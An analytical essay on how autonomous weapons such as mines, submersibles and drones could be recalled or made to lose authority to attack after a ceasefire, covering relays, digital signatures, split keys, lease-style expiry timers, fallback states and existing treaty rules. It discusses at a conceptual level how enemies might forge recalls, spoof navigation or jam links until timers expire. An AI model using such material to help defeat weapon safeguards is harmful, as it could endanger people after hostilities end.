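Relays can help where a jammer or a damaged satellite has cut the link to headquarters but neighbouring drones can still exchange messages. Leys describes CODE, a project by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to write software for groups of drones that cooperate without GPS or satellite links. A drone that received a recall could pass it to the others. But each hop can fail, and if each of five hops works 90% of the time, the message gets through 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Three separate five-hop routes would raise the chance that at least one works to 93%, unless a single jammer blocks all three.

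If the weapon contacts headquarters on a schedule, such as every six hours, a recall order reaches it after three hours on average and six at most. More frequent check-ins shorten the delay but give the enemy more chances to find the weapon, especially a submarine that has to come near the surface. The weapon could also listen for a recall just before each attack, which would prevent most attacks under an outdated order if the signal were strong enough at that moment.

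### What drones do when they lose the link

In June 2026 pilots in Ukraine still flew attack drones by hand most of the way to the target, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch (Valle, 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a drone that locked onto its target and carried on after losing its signal. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment said that by August Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could finish an attack after Russian jamming cut the link.

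Armies have a good reason to build drones that keep going after they lose contact. Defenders put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so a drone that turned back when jammed would be easy to stop. But the same jammers would also block a recall during the last stretch of the flight.

Russia may have removed the control link from one of its cheap attack drones, the Molniya. *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that investigators found a camera and a computer, but no control antenna, on one that had struck a Ukrainian facility. If the drone flies and attacks by itself, as an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister suspects, nobody can recall it after launch.

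Autonomous weapons are no longer rare. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of over 200 km and can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. In September 2026 a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, though it relied on a map that people had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

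For drones with short flights, the most useful recall order is one sent to the people who launch them. If every crew whose drones can fly for at most 40 minutes stopped launching at noon, none of those drones could attack after 12:40, even if no one could contact them. The crews may also be cut off, but they can still learn of a ceasefire from newspapers.

### Why nobody can be sure the message arrived

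Computer scientists use a puzzle called the two generals problem to show why two parties cannot reach complete certainty over an unreliable link. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley that the enemy holds. They will win only if they attack together, but any messenger they send through the valley may be caught.

1. General A sends a messenger to say "attack at dawn". He will not attack yet, because he does not know whether the message arrived.
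2. General B receives it and sends a confirmation. He will not attack yet either, because if the confirmation is lost, A will stay in camp.
3. A receives the confirmation and sends a messenger to say so. Now A does not know whether B received this last message, and the same worry starts again.

A longer exchange doesn't help. Suppose some fixed series of messages could lead to an attack and guarantee that neither general attacks alone, even if the enemy catches some of the messengers. Suppose also that the generals use the shortest such series. The general who sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrives, so he will attack either way. The other general must then also attack either way, or the first would fight alone. They could therefore leave out the last message and have a shorter series that works, which contradicts the assumption that they were using the shortest.

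Recalling a weapon is easier than coordinating an attack, because the weapon can stop without coordinating with anyone. A mine that receives a valid recall can switch itself off without waiting for confirmation that headquarters knows the order arrived. Headquarters will know if it receives an acknowledgement, but if it hears nothing, it cannot tell whether the mine received the order.

Suppose a recall has a 90% chance of reaching a mine, and the mine's reply has a 50% chance of getting back. (The numbers are invented.) Then there is a 45% chance that headquarters hears from the mine, a 45% chance that the mine is off but its reply is lost, and a 10% chance that the mine is still armed. If headquarters hears nothing, the chance that the mine is still armed is

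0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45) ≈ 18%

Headquarters can repeat the order, which helps if the failures were random but not if the mine's receiver is broken. With a one-way channel such as VLF, headquarters never gets a reply, so it can only estimate how likely it is that the order arrived, based on how often such messages do. It should tell the other side that the strait may still be dangerous.

Two enemies would face the full two generals' problem if each had mines in the strait and refused to switch them off until it was certain that the other would do the same. Ceasefires usually avoid this by setting a time when both sides must stop, so neither has to wait for a final confirmation, though each accepts some risk that the other will not comply.

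### Forged recalls and lost keys

An enemy who could forge a recall could switch off a whole fleet of weapons during a war. The usual protection is a digital signature. Headquarters keeps a secret number, the private key, and stores a matching public key in each weapon. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for each message, and the weapon checks the signature with the public key. If anyone changes the message, the check fails. An enemy who captures a weapon can read its public key but cannot sign messages with it. The message also needs a date or serial number, or the enemy could record a recall from one ceasefire and replay it in the next war.

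A signature proves who sent a message, but it doesn't help the message arrive and can slow it down. A common type is 512 bits long, which takes about ten seconds to send over a VLF channel at 50 bits per second, but almost five hours at the speed of the ELF test.

A navy could use a shorter message, a secret 128-bit recall code, for its deepest weapons. Before launch, it would store only a scrambled version of the code in the weapon, made by a process that nobody can practically reverse, so an enemy who opened up the weapon still couldn't find the code. The weapon would scramble any code it received in the same way and check whether the result matched the stored version. Sending the code would take 71 minutes at the ELF test's speed. But each code would work only once and could trigger only one fixed instruction.

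Signatures also fail if someone steals the private key, or if everyone who can use it is dead. The killing of Iran's leaders in 2026 shows that this is a realistic danger. A government can give copies of the key to several officers, but each copy is another one to steal. It can also split the key so that several officers have to act together. Suppose each of five officers has a 20% chance of being dead or unreachable when the ceasefire comes, and a 5% chance that the enemy has stolen their key or their share of it:

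| Who can sign a recall | Chance that nobody can send one | Chance that the enemy can forge one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One particular officer | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of the five | 0.03% | 23% |
| Any three of the five together | 6% | 0.1% |

Requiring any three of the five officers is safer in both respects than relying on one. But the calculation assumes that the officers' fates are independent, and one bomb on a meeting could kill them all. They should work in different places, at least some of them far from the leaders an enemy is likely to target.

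Leys accepts that an enemy might hack his switch, but thinks a military that cannot secure its basic communications is unlikely to win anyway. However, an army with good security overall can still lose one key. His better argument is that a weapon that holds fire when it could lawfully have attacked may lose a military advantage, but attacking when it should have held fire could break the law and restart the war.

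Strict checks can also reject a genuine recall. Leys mentions the film *Crimson Tide*, in which an American submarine has been ordered to launch nuclear missiles. A second message then breaks off halfway, and the captain and his second-in-command have to decide whether to wait. A weapon that accepted only complete, signed messages would discard the fragment and continue under its earlier order. If it stopped for every fragment, an enemy could disable it by transmitting noise.

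Designers can ease this trade-off by requiring less proof for an order to pause than for an order to disarm. A short code could make a mine hold fire for twelve hours while it listened for a complete signed order to disarm. If the mine accepted the short code only once, an enemy who forged it would gain twelve hours, less than 1% of a 60-day mission.

An enemy can also mislead a weapon without forging an order. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Lithuania described how Russia was steering Ukrainian drones onto allied territory by spoofing, or sending false navigation signals. A weapon that received a genuine order to hold fire in one area could still attack there if spoofing made it miscalculate its position.

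### Letting the enemy deliver the recall

A weapon that rejects every order the enemy writes can still accept its own government's order from an enemy ship, because it can check the government's signature regardless of who delivers the message. Warrington, by contrast, had to decide whether to trust the British officer who told him of the peace.

The enemy also has a strong interest in delivering the recall order, because once a ceasefire begins, a cut-off weapon mostly endangers the enemy's ships and soldiers. A government could give the other side a signed recall order for every mine in a strait, and the other side's submarines could broadcast it by sonar before entering. This would work even if the government had lost its own transmitters, and the government would not have to reveal exactly where the mines were.

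The mines would need the right receivers, and the government would have to prepare the messages while its key holders were still alive and reachable. The signed order would also need a start time, and each mine would need a reliable clock. Otherwise the enemy could play the message a day before the ceasefire and send its warships through.

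## When should a weapon's authority to attack expire by itself?

A weapon that may be out of contact for days should lose its authority to attack unless it keeps receiving word that the war continues. The time allowed between messages depends mainly on how often the weapon's communication links fail in wartime and how much harm an attack would do after a ceasefire.

A recall order stops only the weapons it reaches, so a broken receiver can leave a mine armed for months. A weapon with an expiry timer stops attacking unless it keeps receiving renewal messages, which are authenticated statements from headquarters that hostilities continue. Soldiers under mission command, by contrast, take silence from headquarters as consent.

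The drones in Ukraine that fly on after losing their link do the opposite, because they may act alone once contact is lost. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats such backup autonomy as a separate class. A timer doesn't rule it out, but it limits how long the weapon may act alone.

### Leys's 72 hours

Leys illustrates his timer with an uncrewed submersible that is hunting enemy warships in a shipping lane when its navy loses every means of contacting it. If a preset time, "say, 72 hours", passes without confirmation that hostilities are ongoing, the submersible goes back to its peacetime setting. It stays on alert but stops pursuing targets of opportunity. It may fire only in self-defence, under a standard from 1842 that requires the need to be "instant" and "overwhelming".

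Leys compares the timer to a coffee pot's automatic shut-off and to self-deactivating mines. He gives no argument for 72 hours in particular and says only that a timer would greatly reduce the risk of a weapon fighting on after a war.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) considers a swarm of weapons designed so that its own commanders could not contact it, and says that deploying one would mean giving up the option to end hostilities. A timer restores that option after a delay, because a government that can't reach its weapons can still stop them by sending nothing for three days.

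### Bombers that turned back

The US Air Force built a similar default into its nuclear bomber force in the 1950s. It feared that a Soviet attack would destroy the bombers on the ground, so it wanted to launch them on a warning that might be false. The chief of staff reported in *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* that on 1 March 1958 he had ordered the alert force to take off automatically in a defence emergency. Under this system, known as Fail Safe, crews would turn for home at a set point on their route unless they had received a "go" word.

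In tests, the go-ahead had reached 95% of the aircraft, so in a real war about five bombers in a hundred would have gone home by mistake. If the Air Force had instead told crews to fly on unless recalled, and the recall had reached them just as reliably, about five in a hundred would have carried on towards the Soviet Union after a false alarm, which could have started a nuclear war.

The chief of staff added that he would not want to launch missiles on such a warning, because nobody could turn them back.

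Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reports that crews who received the go order had to check it against possible decoys and get another order confirming it. Commanders could still recall the aircraft until the moment of bombing. Time compared Fail Safe to the "dead man's throttle" on a train, which brings the train to an emergency stop if the driver dies and releases the pedal or lever. The Air Force thus combined a default stop with a recall, and a submersible with a timer should likewise keep listening for a recall.

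The bombers are an imperfect comparison for a wartime timer. They took off in peacetime without authority to attack, so turning back left things as they were. A submersible in a war already has authority to attack, and its side loses something each time that authority expires.

### Leases between computers

Computer networks use a closer equivalent, the lease, which gives a machine a right for a limited time. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed it in *Leases* for computers that keep copies of a central server's files. The server must not change a file while a computer still relies on the old version. It can ask each computer for permission, but one of them may have crashed or lost its connection. With a ten-second lease, the server waits at most about ten seconds for the missing computer, because once the lease expires, that computer has to check with the server before using its copy again.

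They contrast this with the Andrew file system, which relied on the server to notify computers of changes. If a notification failed to arrive, a computer could keep using an outdated file. Andrew's designers limited how long this could last by having computers check with the server every ten minutes.

With a lease, a server can treat a right as ended without receiving a reply. This would help a navy whose mine has not acknowledged a recall. If every mine has a 72-hour timer, the navy can stop sending renewals at noon on Monday and agree to a ceasefire at sea from noon on Thursday, because every mine with a working timer would have lost its authority to attack by then. The three days serve the same purpose as a grace period, but the mines would lose their authority during them even if the talks failed.

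The weapon and its government have to agree on when the lease runs out. Gray and Cheriton point out that a lease can fail if the holder's clock runs slow or the grantor's runs fast, while the opposite errors only cause extra messages. If a submersible's clock ran slow, it could sink a ship in a strait that its government had already declared safe. In *Bodega* (2025), a design for distributed databases, the holder stops slightly early and the grantor waits slightly longer. With a 72-hour lease and a ten-minute margin, the submersible would stop attacking 71 hours and 50 minutes after its last renewal, and its government would warn ships away for 72 hours and 10 minutes.

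Ordinary clock error is small compared with these margins. A quartz clock that gains or loses 20 parts per million is off by about five seconds after 72 hours and by less than two minutes after 60 days.

Slow messages matter more. Gray and Cheriton shorten the holder's term to allow for them:

holder's term = server's term − message delay − allowance for clock error

If a renewal takes five hours to reach a submersible, which then starts a new 72-hour count, the submersible's authority to attack would last until 77 hours after headquarters sent the message. Headquarters can avoid this by putting the expiry time in the message, such as "06:00 on 12 May", so that delivery delays don't extend the authority. The submersible then needs a clock that its shore crew set before launch.

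Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a locking program called Redlock, points out that a program can also check that its lease is valid, freeze for several minutes, and then act after the lease has expired. He proposes numbering the leases in rising order and having the storage server reject any request with an old number. A ship can't reject a torpedo launched on expired authority, so the weapon has to do all the checking itself. If its torpedo takes ten minutes to reach a target, the weapon must not launch one in the last ten minutes before its authority expires.

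Numbering is still useful for messages to the weapon. A relay drone might deliver Monday's renewal after Tuesday's recall, and the weapon should then ignore the renewal because its number is lower. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* describes a system built at Google that uses numbers in a similar way to reject messages left over from before a change of server.

### What a renewal message has to say

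A working communications link does not show that a war is still going on. Navies also broadcast to their submarines in peacetime, and navigation satellites transmit continuously. If an armed submersible reset the timer on its authority to attack whenever it received a signal from its navy, routine weather reports could keep it hunting until its batteries ran out.

From September to December 1958, according to the National Security Archive, the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed B-52s from Maine continuously in the air in an exercise called Head Start. Crews received frequent radio messages that required no answer. Only a different message would "commit the crew to combat", so radio contact alone did not authorise an attack.

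Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have the same problem with digital permits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a permit may still be valid after the task is complete. Renewing a weapon's authority should therefore confirm its purpose as well as extend the time. The renewal should specify which enemy the weapon may attack, where, and until when. A government that has made peace with one of two enemies can then renew the authority against the other.

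A person also has to decide to send each renewal. If a computer at headquarters transmits renewals until an officer switches it off, it will keep doing so after an air strike has killed the officers. The timer would then protect only against a broken link. Requiring an officer to sign each renewal fixes this, but the officer may begin to sign without thinking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that frequent requests tire people into granting broad standing approval, while rare ones leave old authority in place. A renewal every four hours means 360 signatures in 60 days. With a 72-hour timer, one signature a day is enough, and a submersible that misses a message still has a day left on its timer when the next one arrives.

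### Forty submersibles

Suppose a navy has 40 submersibles at sea, and each meets a possible target once every 20 days on average, so the fleet has two encounters a day. A ceasefire begins just after the last renewal, no recall arrives, and every submersible has 60 days of endurance left. Without a timer, the fleet would have 120 encounters during the ceasefire.

A short timer prevents most of these, but it also disarms the fleet in wartime whenever the link is down for longer than the timer. Suppose that each outage affects the whole fleet and that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 hours. An outage is then as likely to end in the next hour whether it has lasted one hour or fifty, and the share of outages that outlast a timer of *T* hours is e^(−T/24). Those that outlast it continue for another 24 hours on average, which gives the last column.

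| Timer | Average encounters after the ceasefire | Share of wartime outages that outlast the timer | Average hunting time lost per outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 1 | 61% | 14.6 hours |
| 72 hours | 6 | 5% | 1.2 hours |
| None | 120 | 0% | 0 |

To choose between the timers, the navy needs two more estimates. Suppose it expects ten outages during the war and a 10% chance that a ceasefire will begin and no recall will get through. Over the war, it would lose about 12 encounters with a 12-hour timer and one with a 72-hour timer. Allowing for the 10% chance, the expected number of encounters after the ceasefire is 0.1 with the 12-hour timer and 0.6 with the 72-hour timer.

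So with the shorter timer, the weapon loses 11 chances to attack in wartime and avoids half an encounter in the ceasefire. This is worthwhile only if an encounter in the ceasefire does more than about 22 times as much harm as a missed chance to attack in the war.

The best timer is the one at which an extra hour would cost as much as it saves. If *H* is the harm of an encounter in the ceasefire, measured in missed wartime encounters, that happens when

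10 × e^(−T/24) = 0.1 × H, so T = 24 × ln(100 / H)

The best timer is 72 hours when *H* is 5 and about 12 hours when *H* is 60. When *H* is 100 or more, the submersibles should not attack while out of contact. A more reliable recall channel justifies a longer timer. If the chance of a failed recall were 1% instead of 10%, the best timer for *H* = 60 would rise from about 12 hours to about 68.

The formula's assumption that each extra encounter does the same harm is doubtful, because the first sinking might end the ceasefire. If encounters come at random, the fleet has a 63% chance of at least one within 12 hours of the ceasefire and is almost certain to have one within 72. A one-hour timer would cut the chance to 8%. For the single submersible in Leys's example, the chance within 72 hours is only 14%. His 72-hour timer may be reasonable for one weapon but is probably too long for forty, unless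 the ceasefire starts late enough for the timers to run out first.

Some missions also require long periods without contact. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* expects autonomous strike aircraft to be out of contact, at least intermittently, for twelve hours or more inside enemy defences. A 12-hour timer could expire during an ordinary mission. A planner could instead set the timer to the length of the mission, but should first ask whether the government can tolerate waiting that long for the weapon to stop. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for software agents, each grant of authority records when it expires and the longest acceptable delay before a withdrawal takes effect. Military orders could state the same two figures.

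### What should the weapon do once its authority expires?

A weapon's fallback state is what it does after the timer runs out. None of the options is safe in every case:

| Fallback state | What the weapon does | Main risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire | Stays where it is and does not shoot, even under attack | The enemy may destroy or capture it, and cannot see that it has stopped |
| Self-defence only | Fires only at an immediate threat | It may mistake a minesweeper or a warning shot for an attack |
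| Return | Goes home or to an agreed area | It needs fuel and navigation, and may look like an attacker on the way |
| Surface | Comes up and shows itself | The enemy may seize it, or a ship may run into it |
| Disable | Permanently shuts off its ability to attack | It is useless if the war resumes, and its explosives remain |
| Self-destruct | Blows itself up | The blast may hurt someone or look like an attack, and it destroys the weapon's records |

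Capture is a danger even in peacetime. In December 2016, China seized a US Navy submersible drone (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*).

Leys chooses to let the submersible defend itself, which keeps it from becoming an easy target. But this also leaves the machine to decide what counts as an attack, which was hard even for the crew of B-59. Leys describes how American Patriot missile-defence batteries mistook American or British jets for hostile targets three times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust it.

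In the same article, Leys argues that a swarm of drones should absorb the first attack before shooting back, unless human lives are at risk. He reasons that a swarm can tolerate losing a few drones and that robots are worth less than people. A large submersible is more expensive to lose than one drone in a hundred, but it also has nobody on board. If its timer has expired and it is not protecting anyone, holding fire seems the better choice, since losing the machine would do less harm than sinking a ship in peacetime.

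Designers can also put several states in sequence. In Chubby, a computer whose lease has run out stops using its stored data and waits up to 45 seconds for contact. If contact returns, it resumes; otherwise it treats the session as over. A submersible could hold fire at 72 hours, keep listening for two weeks, and then disable itself if it had received nothing. An anchored mine could do the same. A drone with little fuel has no time to wait, so it should fly home or come down somewhere empty.

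### Can an enemy jam until the timer runs out?

A timer gives the enemy a reason to attack the communications link, because a weapon that receives no signal will lose its authority to attack. Leys answers, as he does for his switch, that a mistaken attack may be unlawful but mistakenly holding fire is not.

He is right about the law but says little about the military disadvantage. If an enemy blocked all renewals for 30 days, the 40 submersibles would hunt for the first three days and miss about 54 encounters over the other 27. A navy might reasonably refuse to build a weapon that an enemy can neutralise so easily.

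A navy could reduce the risk of cut-off weapons fighting on after a ceasefire by changing how long their authority to attack lasts during the war. Gray and Cheriton let the server choose a different term for each lease, and a navy could do the same each time it renews a weapon's authority. It might grant ten days while no talks are in sight and twelve hours once negotiators meet. An enemy could exploit this by opening sham talks and then jamming, but it would have to keep jamming, because the navy could lengthen the term again as soon as one message got through.

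The objection is weak for a drone that flies for 40 minutes, because its crew can authorise it at launch for the whole flight, and jamming won't make the timer expire sooner.

### What if soldiers depend on the weapon?

Suppose an armed ground robot is guarding a road behind an infantry company, and its timer runs out as enemy vehicles approach. To prevent under-reaction, Leys proposes installing rules that let a weapon defend itself. His exception for human life would also let the robot protect the company from an imminent attack, but not shell vehicles ten kilometres away, which might have been its main job.

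The company commander could renew the robot's authority himself over a short-range radio, but he may be cut off too. A robot that Onoda could renew every morning might have kept attacking for 29 years. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a rule for software agents that would help: an agent may not pass on authority for longer than its own will last. If headquarters had given the commander authority for seven days from his last contact, he could keep the robot active only until those seven days ran out. After that, the company would have to fight without it, which is a real loss if the war is still on.

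### Can someone tamper with the clock?

An enemy who could set a weapon's clock forward would make its authority expire early, and someone who wanted the war to continue could extend that authority by setting the clock back. *T-Lease* (2021) considers attackers who change a clock's time or speed, and concludes that a lease must not depend on a time source the attackers control. *TriHaRd* (2025) adds that merely delaying a time message in one direction can shift the receiver's clock.

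Both papers assume an attacker who already controls much of the computer's software. An enemy at sea usually controls only the signals around a submersible, and the obvious attack is to send false satellite signals. The submersible can ignore these by relying on its internal clock, which is accurate enough for this purpose. *LeaseGuard* (2025) found that most of its lease system could run on local timers, as long as the designers knew how far the timers might drift. An enemy who captured the submersible could alter its clock, but by then could also disarm it directly.

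### What if the ceasefire collapses?

If the fighting resumes, a side whose weapons have destroyed themselves will have to replace them. Weapons that are only holding fire can start again when a renewal arrives, but those beyond signal range will remain inactive. The other side may have no timers and could gain an advantage by breaking the truce. Leys's reply about unlawful attacks does not address this worry. A government could, however, ask for timers on both sides in the agreement.

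Restarting a weapon after its authority expires should also require more proof than extending that authority beforehand. One officer's signature might be enough for an extension, but a restart order could restart the war. Requiring three officers to sign that order would make it harder for a single commander who opposes the ceasefire to order the submersibles to attack again.

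## Which rules already make weapons stop or expire?

Since 1907, international law has required some weapons to expire, but no treaty requires states to build autonomous weapons that stop at a ceasefire. Most existing time limits start when someone lays the weapon, launches it or loses control of it, and a ceasefire can begin at any point before they run out.

### One hour for a drifting mine

Sea mines were the first weapons that navies left to act alone for long periods. China was neutral in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, but leftover mines kept sinking boats off its coast. China's delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed five or six hundred of his countrymen.

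The conference agreed on a convention about contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1 forbids unanchored ones unless they become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". This is an expiry timer that starts when control ends, much like the one Leys proposed for submersibles 113 years later. An anchored mine has no time limit but must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

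For anchored mines, states only promised to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". If they stop monitoring a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. When the war ends, each state must remove its own mines and tell the enemy where it laid any off the enemy's coast. A ceasefire may not trigger those last two duties, because the war can legally continue for years.

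Navies have not always kept to the limits. Under the 1907 convention, no contact mine should still be live after an hour adrift, but in September 2022 a drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the loose mines, and Russia never joined the convention.

The San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of naval law that a group of experts published in 1994, has a broader rule. Navies should not lay any mine unless it becomes harmless when it breaks loose or when they otherwise lose control of it. Read literally, this would require Leys's mine in the shipping lane to become harmless as soon as its navy could no longer reach it. A navy could answer that the only control it ever had over an anchored mine was knowing where it was.

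### Thirty days and 120 days on land

The main expiry rules for land mines are in the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The rules are strictest for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, because nobody can mark where each one lands. Every such mine must have a self-destruct device and a backup that disables the mine if that device fails. The backup works by the "irreversible exhaustion of a component", usually a battery, without which the fuse cannot fire.

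A technical annex allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the self-destruct and backup self-deactivation devices combined, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless they are in a marked, fenced and guarded area.

| Time since an army laid 10,000 mines | Most that may still be live |
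| --- | --- |
| Before day 30 | 10,000 |
| Day 30 to day 120 | 1,000 |
| After day 120 | 10 |

To get from 1,000 live mines to 10, the backup has to work in 99% of the mines whose first device failed. The time limits also don't depend on when the fighting ends, so if a ceasefire began on day 10, all 10,000 mines could stay armed for another 20 days without exceeding any of these limits.

The best-known field evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines, according to *Information on U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* (US General Accounting Office, 2002). The Pentagon put the failure rate at one in 10,000, which would have left about 12 duds, but a contractor who cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait found nearly 2,000. Even if there were none anywhere else, that is about 1.7% of the mines used, or about 170 times the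 Pentagon's rate. It is still well below the 10% that the protocol now allows. The contractor's count doesn't show how many of the mines could have exploded, since some had probably never armed and others would have had flat batteries.

Failure rates like these would matter more for machines that move. A mine that fails stays where it is, so people can fence it off, but a submersible could be anywhere within its range. If each of the 40 submersibles in the earlier example had a 10% chance of timer failure, the chance that at least one would keep hunting would be 98.5% (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). If each had a 0.1% chance of timer failure, that figure would drop to 4%.

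The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is looser, but it comes closer than any other treaty rule to making a weapon expire with its mission. As far as feasible, each mine must have a backup that shuts it off when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was placed in position". Since a mine cannot detect that its purpose has ended, in practice an engineer or officer has to guess beforehand how many days it will be needed.

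Most states have gone further and joined the Ottawa treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. They are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so its 30-day and 120-day limits now matter again on NATO's eastern border.

### The American directive

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires tests to show that a weapon will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. The directive doesn't set a number of days. The original 2012 wording, which CNAS quotes, had a similar rule about time but did not mention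 area. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux 2026), a study for the US Army War College published in January, lists no revision after 2023.

He takes the rule to mean that a weapon without guidance must "self-destruct or return to base". The directive requires less, since a weapon that only breaks off its attack also complies.

The time limit also does little for a ceasefire. Suppose a commander sends out a submersible for 60 days and the two governments stop fighting on day 20. The commander's intentions have changed, but the submersible still follows its original limits, and the time limit does not require anyone to build a channel for changing them. The Pentagon's principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for an ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. That would not cover a submersible that torpedoes a warship on day 25, because it is behaving as its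 designers intended.

Another clause bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from choosing new targets when communications fail. A drone that has locked onto its operator's target can therefore keep flying toward it when jammed, but one that would look for another target has to go through the senior review for autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's directive does not apply to mines. Its rule on time and area would therefore not cover the CAPTOR, the torpedo-launching mine in Leys's example, although CNAS counts it as an autonomous weapon.

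Deveraux thinks the directive explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives commanders too little guidance on using them. He proposes a checklist for staff officers planning a mission. It would set the weapon's route, the area where it may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. An expiry timer could enforce that time limit. Orders would also have to give the tactical reasons for using the weapon, such as poor communications. Joint task forces or divisions might approve the most controversial weapons, which would operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could approve others.

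The checklist doesn't cover the end of the war. A staff could add a question about who would stop the weapon, and how, if a ceasefire began an hour after launch. The answer might well change how many days they allow the weapon to operate.

### What the UN talks have produced

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, came closer to a recall duty. Under it, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. They should also limit where and how long a weapon operates and how many attacks it makes on its own. But "and/or" lets a state choose a timer instead of a recall order, and the draft sets no maximum length for the timer. Even if a future treaty kept this wording, a navy could comply with a mine that can't receive a recall order and shuts itself off after a year, provided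 the navy could defend a year as a reasonable limit.

The group's final report, from September 2026, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The CAPTOR would probably count, since it identifies submarines by their sound. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that such a combination need not be fixed. One sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change during a battle. A duty to deactivate "the system" would then be hard to apply, because another sensor could take over from one that was switched off. The rule would have to ensure that every launcher can be reached.

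Some governments accepted the report only because they thought it changed nothing. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said before the adoption that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control.

A position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls for binding rules that would limit the duration, scale and area of autonomous weapons' use. They would also require human supervision, with timely deactivation or, "where necessary", self-destruction, and prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people.

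ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. In the paper's example, soldiers use a civilian bus for a while, but the bus may be carrying only civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. The expert group included this restriction in its December draft but dropped it by the following summer. The restriction would protect the bus passengers but would not help at a ceasefire, because a warship remains military by nature after the fighting stops.

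The review conference of the Convention ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the 128 member states decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block a mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. These talks are unlikely to produce a binding time limit before 2029.

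### What is missing at a ceasefire

| Rule | When the weapon has to stop | Does it cover Leys's mine? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hague convention of 1907 | An hour after control ends, or on breaking loose | No, because it is not a contact mine |
| Amended Protocol II | Up to 30 or 120 days after laying, with permitted failures | No, because it is at sea |
| Directive 3000.09 | When the commander's intended time runs out | No, because it is a mine |
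| UN draft of December 2025 | When someone deactivates it "in a timely manner", or by its own mechanism | Probably, but the draft is not binding |

The 1907 convention applies to the torpedo inside the mine. If the torpedo misses, it must become harmless at once, but a neighbouring mine may wait months for a target.

None of these rules makes a weapon stop because a ceasefire has begun. Under Amended Protocol II, the parties must clear their mines and hand over their records of minefields in areas they no longer control "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities". A lasting ceasefire could count as such a cessation, but a government that expects fighting to resume soon will argue that it doesn't. Either side may also withhold its records while one army is on the other's territory, as is the case when many ceasefires begin. Armies must notify their troops of an armistice, but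 that rule was not written for machines.

Disclosure has slightly better support. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships. The judges relied partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which they thought even more exacting in peace than in war, and not on the Hague convention, which applies in wartime. A lawyer could argue from this ruling that a government must warn shipping about an armed submersible it cannot recall. But the case concerned a state's own waters in peacetime, and nobody has tested the argument for a weapon on the high seas during a truce.

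### What a ceasefire text could borrow

The Korean armistice set deadlines for ending the fighting and for clearing weapons left behind. The two sides' chief delegates signed it at 10:00 on 27 July 1953, and the fighting was to end twelve hours later. Both armies had 72 hours to leave the demilitarised zone. Each side was to report the minefields and safe lanes it knew of there. The two sides had another 45 days to remove the hazards, but the zone still has many mines.

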